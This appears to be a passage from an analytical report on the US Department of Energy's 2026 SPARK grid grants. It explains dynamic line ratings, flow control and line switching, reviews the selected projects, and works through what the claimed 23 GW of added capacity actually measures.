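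Operators can protect themselves by assuming a wind speed that the actual wind will almost certainly exceed, though this gives up part of the gain. Many still hesitate. Georg Rute, whose company Gridraven sells weather-based ratings, told St. John that the engineers who can veto them "don't have the confidence that the forecasts work", which he considers a bigger obstacle than regulation or incentives. Rute has a commercial interest in better forecasts, but the engineers' worry is reasonable given how fast a wire heats. Aidan Tuohy of the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, says AI is increasingly useful for checking ongoing forecasts against historical data from grids operating under similar conditions.

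### Shifting power from a full line to an emptier one

Dynamic ratings raise the limit on a full line, while flow control moves some of its power to other lines instead.

The need for it follows from the way power divides. Suppose two 230 kV lines, each able to carry 400 MW, join the same two substations. Line A is 20 miles long and line B takes a 30-mile route. At 0.8 ohms per mile, their reactances are 16 and 24 ohms. (Resistance is much smaller, and the example ignores it.) Both lines have the same voltages at their ends and the same angle between them, so by the formula P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ, each carries power in inverse proportion to its reactance. Line A's share is

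24 / (16 + 24) = 60%

When line A reaches 400 MW, line B is carrying only 267 MW. The remaining 133 MW of capacity on line B can't be used, because sending more power between the substations would overload line A.

If the utility adds 8 ohms of reactance to line A, both lines have 24 ohms and share the power equally. Together they can then carry 800 MW instead of 667, a gain of 20%. The same approach helps when a utility has rewired only one of two parallel lines. If the new line has a limit of 717 MVA, the old line has a limit of 398 MVA, and each has a reactance of 16 ohms, they can carry 796 MVA together before the old line reaches its limit. Adding about 13 ohms to the old line would let both reach their limits at the same time, for a total of 1,115 MVA.

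These totals ignore the N-1 rule. If lines A and B are the only link between two areas, the safe total is 400 MW with or without flow control, since either line might fail. The device becomes useful when there are other paths. With a third line identical to B, the safe total is what the two remaining lines can carry after the worst failure. That is 667 MW if power divides naturally between line A and one of the longer lines, and 800 MW with the extra 8 ohms on line A.

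Utilities can change how power divides among lines in several ways. A series reactor, which is a large coil, adds reactance to a line, and a series capacitor reduces it. A phase-shifting transformer changes the angle δ instead. Newer modular devices use power electronics to inject a small voltage in series with the line, imitating a higher or lower reactance that an operator can adjust as conditions change.

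Adding reactance to line A reduces the stability margin of the whole path and increases the voltage drop. Removing 8 ohms from line B with series capacitors would also equalise the pair, and would help voltage and stability, but badly chosen capacitors can cause damaging oscillations in nearby generators. Flow control also needs a line with spare capacity to take the diverted power. When every path into a city is nearly full, the city needs higher ratings, new wires or new lines.

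### Relieving a bottleneck by switching a line off

Topology optimisation relies on the same physics and needs almost no new equipment. The operator may even increase what the grid can carry by taking a line out of service.

Suppose a line rated at 600 MW runs beside an old one rated at 200 MW, and both have the same reactance. They share the power equally, so the old line is full when the total reaches 400 MW. If the operator switches the old line off, the 600 MW line can carry its full rating. More often, the operator splits a substation electrically in two by opening a connection inside it, which sends power around the congested path.

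Operators have long made such moves from experience. Software can search far more of them, and 20 switches, each open or closed, allow more than a million combinations. For each promising combination, the software has to check voltages and simulate the loss of every important line and generator. A switching plan that relieves today's bottleneck is no use if the next failure would black out the area. In the two-line example it would, unless another route could take over the 600 MW. Customers along the old line also need a supply from one end or the other.

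The best switching arrangement changes with demand and with which power stations are running. Switching can therefore lower congestion costs in many hours without providing capacity that a planner could promise to a new factory all year. Dynamic ratings partly share this limit, which matters when adding up the gains from the SPARK projects.

### What utilities have measured

Most of the field results concern dynamic ratings, and PPL's are the best known in the United States. Jaffe (2026), in *U.S. DOE launches $1.9 billion program to add advanced technologies*, reports that PPL raised its line ratings by 15% and saved $64 million in congestion costs. Jaffe takes the savings figure from a report by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a grid-planning research organisation. The Department of Energy says that the equipment covers lines spanning 31 miles and that PPL avoided a $12 million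 reconductoring project.

A 15% increase in capacity can save so much partly because of how grid operators usually count congestion. If a line is full at 400 MW for 1,000 hours a year, and electricity costs $50 more per megawatt-hour on the far side, the congestion cost is the price gap multiplied by the whole flow, or $20 million. If 60 MW of extra capacity is just enough to close the gap, all $20 million disappears, but the extra 60 MW cuts generation costs by at most $3 million. The other $17 million is a change in who pays whom, which customers may welcome but which doesn't reduce the cost of producing electricity.

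The $64 million figure also depends on the period used for comparison, which neither account states. Congestion varies widely with fuel prices, weather and outages, and it fell by almost half nationally from 2022 to 2023. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any such fall would look like an effect of the sensors. PPL's result is good evidence that dynamic ratings can relieve an expensive bottleneck, but weaker evidence for the exact amount.

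Other utilities have reported gains from 6% to 30%:

| Utility | Deployment | Reported gain in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Oncor, Texas | Sensors across its Texas operations | 6–14% |
| PPL, Pennsylvania | Lines spanning 31 miles | 15% |
| Duquesne Light, Pennsylvania | Pilot programme | 25% |
| Elia, Belgium | Across its transmission grid | 30% on average |

The Oncor and Duquesne Light figures come from the Department of Energy, and Elia's from St. John. They aren't strictly comparable. Texas utilities were adjusting ratings for air temperature long before the federal deadline, which may have left less for Oncor's sensors to add, and some places are windier than others. Still, the results fit the 10% to 30% range that the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) gives for grid-enhancing technologies. They are far below the 83% for the breezy hour, as expected, because they cover many kinds of weather.

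The average gain in capacity can also differ from the gain in the hours when it is most needed. Dynamic ratings help most on cold or windy days, so they could ease winter price spikes, as Wright hopes, provided the cold spell is not also calm. They help least on hot, still afternoons, when the fixed rating may be about right and both air conditioners and data centres need power.

Entergy has one of the largest rating projects with published details in the SPARK round. The opinion article *Entergy's $13.7M DOE Grant for Grid-Enhancing Tech* (Kowalski, 2026) describes a four-year plan to put sensors and substation upgrades on 1,125 miles of line in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Entergy is aiming for at least 25% more transfer capability on selected corridors, which is DOE's minimum for digital upgrades. It modeled gains of 29% to 61%, depending on the segment. Those gains are well above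 most of the measured results, although Entergy may have picked segments that suit the method.

The federal grant is about $12,000 a mile, compared with $2.4 million a mile for PPL's Montour project. Even if Entergy matches the grant with its own money, the Montour figure is about 100 times as high. New wires add far more capacity per mile, even on hot afternoons, but at this price a utility can afford to fit sensors on many lines and find out which ones need rewiring.

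Utilities have been slow to buy this equipment even though it is cheap. Critics of the industry, whose case Daly summarises, say this is because regulators let utilities earn a return on what they invest, which makes an expensive new line worth more to shareholders than a cheap sensor. Kowalski wants DOE to make recipients redo their transmission plans with the new capacity included, and justify any new line by the need that remains. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of for-profit utilities, replies that its members invest heavily in new technology every year. Both the incentive and the engineers' distrust of forecasts probably play a part. A grant covers much of the cost, but operators will have no more reason to trust a forecast until they have used one for a few seasons.

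FirstEnergy plans to test two grid technologies on a line between Butler and Karns City, Pennsylvania, in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FirstEnergy Plans Grid Technology Trial on Pennsylvania Transmission Line* (2026).

### Sensors and new wires together: Pitch Aeronautics and Ameren

Ameren (2026) announced on 28 October that DOE had selected its project with Pitch Aeronautics, an Idaho drone company, to raise the capacity of existing lines in Missouri and Illinois. Pitch is the lead applicant, and the host utilities are Ameren Missouri, Ameren Illinois and the Farmington Electric Utility System, a municipal utility in New Mexico. The application requests $37,034,911, or 49% of the $75,565,842 total. EconoTimes, which gives the fullest account, notes that these details may change before DOE signs an agreement.

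For the project, Pitch will place sensors along Ameren's network, and its software will use current and forecast weather to calculate safe limits, which operators can adjust as conditions change. Ameren will also replace the conductors on two high-voltage segments, and expects their transfer limits to more than double in any weather.

The doubling Ameren claims is plausible if its existing wires have a low temperature limit and the substations can handle the extra current. The carbon-core wire in the earlier example carried about 1,800 amperes, 80% more than an ACSR wire at 100 °C. But many older lines have a lower temperature limit. At 75 °C, the same ACSR wire could carry only about 730 amperes in hot, nearly still air, so the carbon-core wire would carry two and a half times as much.

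New wires provide capacity that operators can count on during a hot, calm afternoon, and the sensors add more in cooler or windier weather. The percentage gains don't simply multiply, though, because cooler air makes less difference to a wire at 180 °C, which is already far hotter than the air on a summer day. In the breezy hour of the earlier example, a dynamic rating would add about 52% to the carbon-core wire's limit, compared with 83% for the old wire. In amperes, the carbon-core wire's gain is slightly larger, at about 930 compared with 855.

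Ameren was already running a smaller trial with another supplier. In March, Ameren (2026) described plans to clamp 30 sensors from the Norwegian company Heimdall Power onto some of its most congested lines. It had installed the first 15 in December 2025 and planned to add the rest during 2026, using what it learned to decide on further deployments. SPARK applications were due seven weeks after that announcement, so Ameren had little more than one winter of data when it committed to seeking a larger system. The pilot can still influence the design while DOE and Pitch negotiate the award.

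Ameren expects the project to reduce congestion and make it easier to connect new power stations, but has not estimated what customers would save. It doesn't see the project as a substitute for new lines. Shawn Schukar, who heads its transmission business, has said the technology can also show where and when the company needs to build. Ameren and its partners applied to SPARK on 20 May for another $250 million towards 216 miles of new 345 kV line across Missouri, which they expect to add 1.5 to 2.5 GW, according to Ameren Missouri's *EIR Second Quarter 2026 Report* (2026).

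## How the selected projects divide among the methods, and whether any build new lines

Press reports and announcements from DOE and the companies give enough detail to compare six of the 31 selected projects. Those six account for about $702 million, or 37%, of the federal money. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

| Recipient | States | Method | Miles | Expected gain | Federal money | Total cost |
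|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL Electric Utilities | Pennsylvania | Reconductoring, perhaps with new towers | 29.3 | – | Up to $71.5 million | – |
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | Tennessee, Alabama, North Carolina | Advanced conductors and grid-management technology | About 125 | About 1,900 MW | $79.8 million | $159.7 million |
| Pitch Aeronautics, with Ameren | Missouri, Illinois, New Mexico | Dynamic line ratings, and new conductors on two segments | – | More than double on the two segments | $37.0 million | $75.6 million |
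| Entergy | Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi | Sensors and substation upgrades | 1,125 | At least 25% on selected corridors | $13.7 million | – |
| Colorado Energy Office, with Xcel Energy | Colorado, Kansas, Texas | Moving and enlarging a link between two grids | 28, in one report | 490 MW | $250 million | $1.2 billion |
| Oklahoma | Oklahoma, Colorado | New direct-current line | 300 | – | $250 million | – |

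New conductors are the most common method among the six projects. PPL, TVA and Ameren will install them on existing lines, and Colorado's project also involves higher-voltage wires. The TVA, Entergy and Pitch projects include sensors or control software. TVA's project uses both methods because DOE wanted applicants to combine new wires with other technology. None of the six is mainly about flow control or topology optimisation.

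This sample is skewed toward large grants. It includes the two largest of the round, and the other 25 projects will receive about $48 million each on average. It also covers a much larger share of the money than of the work. PPL and TVA together account for about 154 of the more than 1,500 miles that DOE expects recipients to reconductor or rebuild, and Entergy accounts for 1,125 of the nearly 21,000 miles due to get grid-enhancing technologies.

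### TVA's 125 miles

TVA, a federally owned utility, has the clearest example of what SPARK was designed to fund. It plans to upgrade about 125 miles of existing line, which should add about 1,900 MW of transmission capacity and reduce congestion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (2026).

The cost works out to $1.3 million a mile. PPL's earlier 16-mile rebuild cost more than twice as much per mile, so TVA is probably keeping most of its towers. The expected gain is realistic, at least as a sum of the gains on separate lines. Six lines like the 20-mile, 230 kV example, rewired with carbon-core conductors, would total 120 miles and gain a combined 1,800 MW or so.

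In the same October release, DOE announced a separate $250 million award to TVA under GRIP, the wider programme to which SPARK belongs. That money is for 84 transmission and distribution projects across eight states, which DOE expects to add about 2.5 GW at a total cost of $581 million. DOE puts federal support for the two awards at $329.8 million combined, which leaves $79.8 million for the SPARK project, half of its cost.

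### An existing route can hold a new line

In the Department of Energy's announcement of the selections, Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza said the projects were "maximizing the capacity of existing lines". TVA's project fits that description well, but the programme's rules also allowed other kinds of projects.

On its funding page, the Department of Energy lists three kinds of project that it prioritised. Two of them, reconductoring with advanced conductors and technology that increases the usable capacity of existing equipment in real time, upgrade existing lines. The third is "large-scale, cross-regional transmission upgrades and coordinated planning". Some pairs of regions have few strong lines between them, and reconductoring is only possible where a line already exists.

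DOE's preference for existing rights of way does not rule out new lines either, because a utility can build one on land it already holds, for instance beside an older line.

Some utilities clearly thought new lines were eligible. Ameren and its partners, for example, asked for $250 million towards their new line across Missouri. They do not seem to have received the full amount, if they received anything, because Wilson (2026) reports in *Colorado to Receive $250 Million to Improve Transmission Links* that the largest grants went to Colorado and Oklahoma, at $250 million each, and a full award to Missouri would have equalled them.

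### The state awards

The biggest grants went to states because of how DOE divided the money. McDonald and colleagues describe a topic area that had $862 million for three to eight awards of roughly $100 million to $250 million each and required recipients to cover at least half the cost. That description matches the grid innovation area, and the Colorado and Oklahoma grants are both at the top of the range.

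State agencies in Indiana and Ohio reportedly won awards too, bringing the total for the four states to $810 million. DOE's funding page does not give that total, but it is consistent with the rules, since it would use 94% of the $862 million. Indiana and Ohio would then receive $310 million between them. With a minimum of about $100 million each, neither could receive much more than $210 million.

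If the total is right, four of the 31 projects take 43% of the federal money, and the other 27 get an average of about $40 million. Any description of the whole programme therefore depends heavily on what the states build. The routes and methods of the Indiana and Ohio projects are still unclear, so the calculations below treat their money as undetermined.

Utilities and private developers could not apply on their own in this topic area, so the formal recipient is often not the builder. In Colorado, the recipient is the Colorado Energy Office, a state agency, but Xcel Energy will do the work and pay most of the cost.

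### Colorado's link to the Eastern grid

The United States has three main grids. Colorado lies entirely in the Western grid and Kansas in the Eastern one (Best, 2026, *A big widening of this narrow electronic highway*). Texas has its own grid, which covers about three quarters of the state but leaves out part of the Panhandle region, where Xcel has customers. Xcel's connection "to Texas" leads to that area, which is in the Eastern grid, and not to the grid that serves Houston and Dallas.

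All three grids are designed to run at 60 cycles a second, but they are not synchronized. If an ordinary alternating-current line joined a grid running at 60.00 cycles a second to one running at 59.99, the angle δ between the line's two ends would widen by 3.6 degrees every second and go through a full circle in 100 seconds. The power on the line depends on sin δ, so it would surge one way for 50 seconds and then the other way for 50. Protective relays would disconnect the line well before that.

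Engineers avoid the problem by converting the power twice. At a converter station, electronic switches turn alternating current from one grid into direct current, which has no cycles, and a second set of switches turns it back into alternating current in step with the other grid. A station with both sets in one building is called a back-to-back tie. Best counts only seven ties between the Eastern and Western grids, six in the United States and one in Canada, all with limited capacity.

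The Colorado project is the Lamar Tie, in the south-east of the state. Wilson reports that the project will move the connection to the May Valley substation, which has a higher capacity, and raise the power it can carry from 210 to 700 MW. Best places the present tie at May Valley, but the tie's name and Wilson's account both suggest that it is elsewhere near the town of Lamar. The work will extend into south-western Kansas.

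Wilson attributes the gain to higher-voltage wires, but they can explain only part of it. All power crossing between the grids must pass through a converter, so converter capacity limits how much the tie can carry. Increasing the tie's capacity from 210 to 700 MW requires at least 490 MW of additional converter capacity.

#### What the 28 miles could be

Jaffe (2026), in *Cash from feds will spark $1.2B electric transmission project in eastern Colorado*, calls this a 28-mile project. That report is the only source for the figure, which cannot be the length of the whole connection because Lamar is more than 100 miles north of the Texas border. It could well be the length of line that Xcel has to build or replace to bring the connection into May Valley.

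Xcel's Colorado project costs $1.2 billion, or $43 million a mile over 28 miles, at least six times the estimate per mile for PPL's Montour project. This suggests that most of the money will go to things other than the wires on those 28 miles, such as converters, substations and perhaps work on other lines. The project costs about $2.4 million for each megawatt added, compared with about $84,000 for TVA's. The higher cost could still be worthwhile, because Xcel is enlarging one of the few places where two grids can share power, while TVA is strengthening lines within one grid. Sharing is worth most when one grid is short of power and the other has plenty.

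#### What the $1.2 billion covers

Accounts differ on whether this project alone costs $1.2 billion. Best describes that figure as the cost of the investment that would triple the connection between the grids. *Colorado, Xcel to receive $250 million federal award* (Thakore, 2026) describes a set of investments that the award will help complete, and Wilson also places the project within a larger group, called the Colorado-to-Texas Western-Eastern Interior Modernization Initiative.

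Xcel's contribution suggests that the whole $1.2 billion is the cost of the project DOE selected, even if the project has several parts. Wilson says the company is providing an 80% match. If that means 80% of the total cost, the $250 million federal grant is the remaining 20%, and the total is $1.25 billion, which is close to $1.2 billion. If it meant 80% of the grant, Xcel would pay $200 million of a $450 million total, which would break the rule that recipients cover at least half.

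Xcel had already included the work in its ten-year transmission plan. Will Toor, who directs the Colorado Energy Office, said the grant would let the work go ahead much sooner and at a lower cost to customers. At least part of the federal money is therefore paying to have the work done earlier, as with PPL's rebuilds near Montour. Thakore reports that the award will take months to finalise, so the schedule could still change.

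#### Room for 2,000 megawatts

The connection could one day carry 2,000 MW, according to Wilson, but that would probably take more than the planned upgrade. If the line runs at 345 kV, as Xcel's large new lines in eastern Colorado do, a single circuit with a typical surge impedance of 285 ohms has a natural load of about 418 MW. By the planning curve described earlier, a 100-mile circuit could carry about 2.1 times that, or roughly 880 MW, which is enough for the project's 700 MW. To reach 2,000 MW, Xcel would need more circuits or a higher voltage, as well as another 1,300 MW of converters, so the project may lead to new lines later.

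For now, Xcel is mainly enlarging an existing tie. Wilson reports that the project modernises existing equipment and lines, and notes that this suits a March executive order favouring existing rights of way. But moving the tie to another substation may well require a short stretch of new line. Because the project also involves converters, which make it a much bigger job than replacing wires, "existing infrastructure" describes it better than "existing lines".

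### The Three Corners Connector

The Oklahoma award is a clearer exception. Berg (2026) reported it in *Oklahoma getting federal grant to improve power grid* on the day of the announcement. Best describes a second $250 million grant that involves a planned 300-mile direct-current line between Pueblo, Colorado, and Guymon, in the Oklahoma Panhandle.

Two weeks later, *US DoE selects Three Corners Connector for SPARK programme* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported what sounded like an additional award, saying that DOE had chosen the project to negotiate for possible SPARK funding. Enerdata's *Three Corners Connector (US) secures potential federal support* (2026) notes that the news came from the project's own press release, dated 8 October.

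The two are almost certainly the same project. Grid United, the private developer behind the Three Corners Connector, plans it as a direct-current line between the Pueblo area and the Oklahoma Panhandle, which matches the line Best describes. A private developer would have needed a state or other public body to apply for such a grant, which explains why the September reports named Oklahoma as the recipient. DOE had about $1.9 billion to award, and the 31 selections already used $1.9 billion, leaving no room for another $250 million in October. Companies have also been slow to publicise their selections. Ameren, for example, announced its own on 28 October. All 31 projects had reached the stage of entering negotiations in September.

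#### Why the line needs a new route

The Lamar Tie does both halves of the conversion at one site, while the Three Corners Connector would do them 300 miles apart, with a converter station in each grid and a direct-current line between them. There is no direct-current line between Pueblo and Guymon to rewire, so the developer has to build one. The new line may be able to follow existing corridors for part of the way, but it would still need new towers and wires and the right to put them there.

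Direct current suits this distance because reactance does not impede it when it is steady. The angle and voltage limits that restrict long alternating-current lines mostly disappear, so even a 500-mile direct-current line can run close to its thermal limit if its converters are large enough. The line's power is its voltage times its current. With one wire at +500 kV relative to ground and the other at −500 kV, each carrying 1,000 amperes, the line delivers 1,000 MW.

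Converters are expensive, so utilities seldom use direct current for short lines. But any link between the Eastern and Western grids needs converters anyway, so running a direct-current line between the two ends adds only the cost of the wires, towers and land.

The Three Corners Connector's schedule is harder to reconcile with SPARK's emphasis on speed. Under the 48-month limit, the developer would have to finish by about the start of 2031, but long new lines take around ten years on average, according to Wiser and colleagues. The project could meet the deadline if the developer has already done much of the early work, or if the grant covers only a part that can be finished sooner, such as one of the converter stations. Otherwise it has the same permitting and land problems that made upgrades attractive.

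### How far "existing lines" is accurate

Of the six projects in the table, four upgrade existing lines, one enlarges an existing link and may add a short stretch of line, and one builds a new line. The money divides very differently:

| What the project does | Projects | Federal money | Share of $1.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades existing lines | 4 | $202 million | 11% |
| Enlarges an existing link (Colorado) | 1 | $250 million | 13% |
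| Builds a new line (Oklahoma) | 1 | $250 million | 13% |
| Undetermined | 25 | About $1.2 billion | 63% |

If every undetermined project upgrades existing lines, 29 of the 31 projects fit the description, or 30 if the Colorado project counts. Those projects would receive 74% of the federal money without Colorado, or 87% with it. These figures are upper limits, and any new line in Indiana, Ohio or elsewhere would lower them.

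DOE's mileage totals suggest that the true figures are not far below those limits. Without PPL and TVA, about 1,350 miles of reconductoring and rebuilding remain, which would take about $860 million at TVA's federal cost of $640,000 a mile. The remaining 20,000 or so miles of grid-enhancing technologies would take another $240 million at Entergy's $12,000 a mile. The total is $1.1 billion, nearly all of the undetermined money. This is only a rough check because costs vary widely (PPL's grant is almost four times TVA's per mile), but it leaves little money for a second new line on the scale of Oklahoma's.

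It is unclear whether DOE counted the 300-mile Oklahoma line in its total of more than 1,500 miles. Its announcement mentions miles to "reconductor or rebuild" and miles of grid-enhancing technologies, and a new line fits neither category. If DOE included the line, up to a fifth of the mileage presented as upgrades would be new construction. If it did not, the total omits the construction supported by one of its two largest grants.

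New construction could make up a larger share of the $5.25 billion total than of the federal money, because recipients' contributions vary so much between projects. Together, recipients are contributing $1.45 billion more than the government. Colorado accounts for about $700 million of that difference, assuming DOE counted the project's full $1.2 billion cost. If all the other recipients at least match their grants, as TVA does, Oklahoma's project can account for no more than the remaining $750 million. Oklahoma's new line would then make up between $500 million, with an equal match, and $1.25 billion of the total, or 10% to 24%. The Colorado and Oklahoma projects together would make up 32% to 47%.

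## What the 23 gigawatts measure

The Department of Energy (DOE) wrote in its September release that new wires and grid-enhancing technologies would together make "over 23 gigawatts of additional electricity capacity available". In the same release, Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza cited more than 20 GW of "grid capacity". Howland also used "grid capacity" in the trade press, while Daly wrote for the Associated Press that the projects would "produce" the 23 GW. DOE has published no method for the figure, but the programme's rules and a later release make it fairly clear what DOE added up.

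### Four possible meanings

Officials and engineers use "capacity" for at least four quantities:

- Added line ratings are the increases in what each line may carry, summed over all the lines.
- Added transfer capability is the extra power that can move reliably from one area to another, even after the loss of any single line.
- Added deliverable power at peak is the extra power that would reach customers in the hour of highest demand, given that hour's weather and the power stations with output to spare.
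- New generation is the output of additional power stations.

The same upgrade can produce different megawatt figures depending on what is measured. Suppose two 500 MW lines connect a group of power stations to a city, and the utility rewires both to carry 750 MW. Their combined rating rises by 500 MW, but transfer capability rises by only 250 MW, because under the N-1 rule one line must be able to carry the full load if the other fails. The upgrade adds no generation, so if the power stations have only 100 MW to spare at the peak, the city can receive only 100 MW more in that hour.

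### Why the projects do not produce electricity

The word "produce" suggests new generation, and DOE's phrase "electricity capacity" can be read the same way because energy statistics often use it for power stations. DOE officials have encouraged this confusion before. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm compared the 13 GW from an earlier set of grid grants, announced in August 2024, to "six and a half Hoover Dams of power", according to Power Magazine's *$2.2B for 13 GW of New Transmission Capacity* (2024).

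SPARK pays for wires, sensors, converters and software, none of which generates electricity. Its rules also largely exclude power stations. The full funding notice, reproduced in *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA)* on the grant-search site Grantable, bars new generating plants from the grid resilience area, as the 2021 law requires. In the smart grid area, it bars spending on generation that does not directly support smart-grid functions. DOE also refused to consider any project that included wind or solar generation. The grid innovation area has no explicit ban on other kinds of power station, but DOE sought transmission and planning projects there.

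New wires can deliver more of the power that plants generate by cutting losses, but they produce none themselves. In the earlier 20-mile example, the saving was under 1% of what the line carried, and it disappeared at the new full load.

An upgrade can, however, give customers more power from existing plants. If a 500 MW plant sits behind a line that can carry only 400 MW, raising the line's limit to 600 MW lets the plant deliver its remaining 100 MW. The other 100 MW of new line capacity goes unused until someone builds another plant or connects the line to one with spare output. DOE listed access to existing generation among the benefits it wanted, and asked applicants to quantify how much "stranded or underused generation" their projects would make deliverable.

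The 23 GW of grid capacity could support much less than 23 GW of new demand. If every plant in a region is already running at full output on the hottest afternoon of the year, better lines help only by bringing in power from a neighbouring region that has a surplus.

### What DOE asked applicants to calculate

In all three topic areas, each applicant had to state the transfer capability before its project and the projected capability afterwards, in megawatts, along with the percentage increase. It had to support these figures with standard engineering models, simulations or validated performance data.

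By the application deadline in May, DOE should therefore have had a megawatt figure for each of the 31 projects it later selected. Most plausibly, DOE added up those figures to get 23 GW. The National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA)* (2026), the official listing for the competition, supports this reading. In it, the laboratory asks for measurable improvements in "electric grid capacity", the term Jereza used, and then for an explanation of how the technologies would expand transfer capability.

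DOE has added project figures together in other cases. In October, it combined the 1,900 MW from TVA's SPARK project with about 2,500 MW from TVA's other grant and announced more than 4,300 MW of additional grid capacity. The second grant covers local distribution as well as transmission. Power often reaches a customer over a high-voltage line and then local distribution lines, so if both projects improve the same route, the sum counts some of the same power twice.

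Applicants could also have measured different things. DOE's performance goals for physical upgrades refer to "power-carrying or transfer capability", and a line's power-carrying capability is its rating. The detailed requirements specify only transfer capability, but an applicant could have calculated it for one line, a corridor or the boundary between two regions. Ameren's claim for its new conductors concerns two line segments, according to EconoTimes. For Colorado, the gain is in how much power can cross between two grids.

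### The 50% and 25% goals

The Department of Energy (DOE) set a goal of at least 50% more power-carrying or transfer capability for physical upgrades such as reconductoring, and at least 25% more transfer capability for operational and digital upgrades such as dynamic line ratings and topology optimisation. DOE's webinar slides list the same thresholds.

A 400 MW line would have to reach 600 MW with new wires, or 500 MW with sensors and software. With both upgrades and the full gain from each, the limit would be 700 MW if the 25% gain from sensors and software applies to the original line, or 750 MW if it applies to the rewired one. The first figure is probably closer, since the percentage gains don't simply multiply.

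The 50% goal is modest for a short line limited by heat. The carbon-core wire in the earlier example gained 80%, and even a conventional ACSS wire would gain about 55% at 150 °C. The digital goal is harder to meet. Utilities have reported gains of 6% to 30% from dynamic ratings. At the 6% to 14% that Oncor measured, a 400 MW line would gain 24 to 56 MW instead of 100 MW. If applicants based their forecasts on the goal rather than on field results like these, the 23 GW total is too high.

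Not every project had to meet the goals, either. DOE required applicants to support at least one benefit from a list, and the two thresholds appear under only one heading, so an applicant could have offered better reliability or lower costs instead. But DOE repeated the 50% figure when describing the reconductoring it wanted for grid resilience and the transmission upgrades it wanted for grid innovation, so applicants in those areas had a strong reason to meet it.

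### Lines in a row

The gains on separate lines do not simply add up to the gain for the grid. For example, a path made of several lines in a row can carry no more than its lowest-capacity part.

Suppose power reaches a city over two 400 MW lines in series, with a substation between them, and the utility raises each line to 600 MW. The combined ratings grow by 400 MW, but the path can carry only 200 MW more. With five such lines in series, the combined ratings would grow by 1,000 MW, but the path could still carry only 200 MW more. If the utility upgrades only one of the two lines, the path can still carry only 400 MW.

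The problem is worse when different companies own the lines and each applies to upgrade its own, because each estimate depends on what the applicant assumes about the other line. An applicant that leaves the other line at 400 MW in its model will find no gain, while one that assumes the other upgrade will go ahead will find a gain of 200 MW. DOE's sum could then be 0, 200 or 400 MW, although the true gain from doing both is 200 MW. DOE asked for the increase attributable to each project, which favours the first assumption, but it did not explain in the notice how to treat a neighbour's plans.

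The 31 projects are in 26 states, so most are probably too far apart for double counting between them to matter much. Double counting is more likely within a project, where a utility may upgrade several lines on the same path.

### Lines side by side

Parallel lines cause a different problem because of the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working if any one line fails. If two parallel 500 MW lines are the only link between two areas, raising one to 750 MW adds 250 MW of rating, but the safe transfer stays at 500 MW because that is all the other line can carry alone.

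The loss is smaller where there are more lines. If a utility raises the limit of each of n identical parallel lines by the same amount g, the sum of the ratings grows by n × g, while the safe transfer grows by (n − 1) × g. The share of the new rating that becomes transfer capability is therefore

(n − 1) / n

The safe transfer across a group of parallel lines is the power they can still carry if one fails. If a utility upgrades every line in a group of identical lines by the same amount, the safe transfer rises by half of the added capacity for two lines, two thirds for three and 90% for ten. If it upgrades only two of three 500 MW lines to 750 MW each, and power still divides equally, the third line limits the safe transfer to 1,000 MW, the same as before. A flow-control device could raise it to 1,250 MW by moving power off the old line.

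A gain in transfer capability can also be larger than the gain in rating that causes it. In a network with many paths, planners calculate what share of each additional megawatt the first line to fill up would carry after the worst failure. Then, until something else becomes the limit,

gain in transfer capability = gain in the line's limit / the line's share

If the limiting line carries a quarter of each additional megawatt, raising its limit by 100 MW allows another 400 MW to move between the two areas. Rewiring a short stretch of line can therefore increase transfer capacity by much more than it increases the line's own rating.

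A sum of line ratings usually overstates what the grid gains when utilities upgrade whole corridors, because the lines along a corridor are in series. It can understate the gain when utilities upgrade only single bottlenecks.

The capacities of links between the Eastern and Western grids are easier to add up. Converters control how much power crosses each link, so the flow on one does not depend on the impedance of the others. Colorado's extra 490 MW should be close to a true gain in transfer capability if the ordinary lines at each end can supply and absorb it. *DOE-funded transmission projects could boost East-West transfer capacity 440%* (Howland, 2026) reports on a group of such projects, the latest a 1.8 GW direct-current line in Wyoming. It is unclear how many of them belong to SPARK, but the 440% figure is much easier to check than the 23 GW because it refers to a single boundary that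 only a few links cross.

### A gain that depends on the weather

Dynamic ratings add another difficulty because the gain changes from hour to hour. Using the percentages in the earlier ACSR example, a 400 MW line limited only by heat would gain 332 MW in a cool breeze but lose 52 MW on a hot, nearly windless day.

An applicant can summarise this with an average, but an average can hide a lack of extra capacity in the hours when it matters most. For example, a line that gains 111 MW in 90% of hours and nothing in the hottest 10% gains 100 MW on average, which exactly meets DOE's 25% goal.

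The notice does not specify a season or hour for the required values. DOE asked applicants to state in their earlier, shorter concept papers how far their projects would improve the power delivered "during critical hours", but only if this applied to them. Some of the 23 GW may therefore be available all year and some only in favourable weather.

Adding up the average gains of lines along a path also overstates how much more the path can carry. Suppose two 400 MW lines run in series through different valleys, and each gains 200 MW in half the hours and nothing in the rest. If the weather in the two valleys is independent, both lines have the extra capacity in only a quarter of the hours. Each line gains 100 MW on average, for a sum of 200 MW, but the path gains an average of only 50 MW. Neighbouring valleys usually have similar weather, so the real gain would be between 50 and 100 MW.

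### A rough check against the mileage

The following estimates are rough arithmetic and do not come from DOE. They show what the total would be if every mile met DOE's goals and DOE simply added up the line ratings.

Converting the 1,500 miles of new wires and 21,000 miles of grid-enhancing technologies into megawatts requires assumptions about how long a typical line is and how much it carries now. The table uses two lengths and two capacities. The 400 MW capacity is typical of the 230 kV examples, and 120 MW is about what a 69 kV line delivers at 1,000 amperes. SPARK was also open to such lower-voltage lines.

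| Typical line | New wires, +50% | Grid-enhancing technologies, +25% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW, 20 miles | 15 GW | 105 GW | 120 GW |
| 400 MW, 50 miles | 6 GW | 42 GW | 48 GW |
| 120 MW, 20 miles | 4.5 GW | 31.5 GW | 36 GW |
| 120 MW, 50 miles | 1.8 GW | 12.6 GW | 14 GW |

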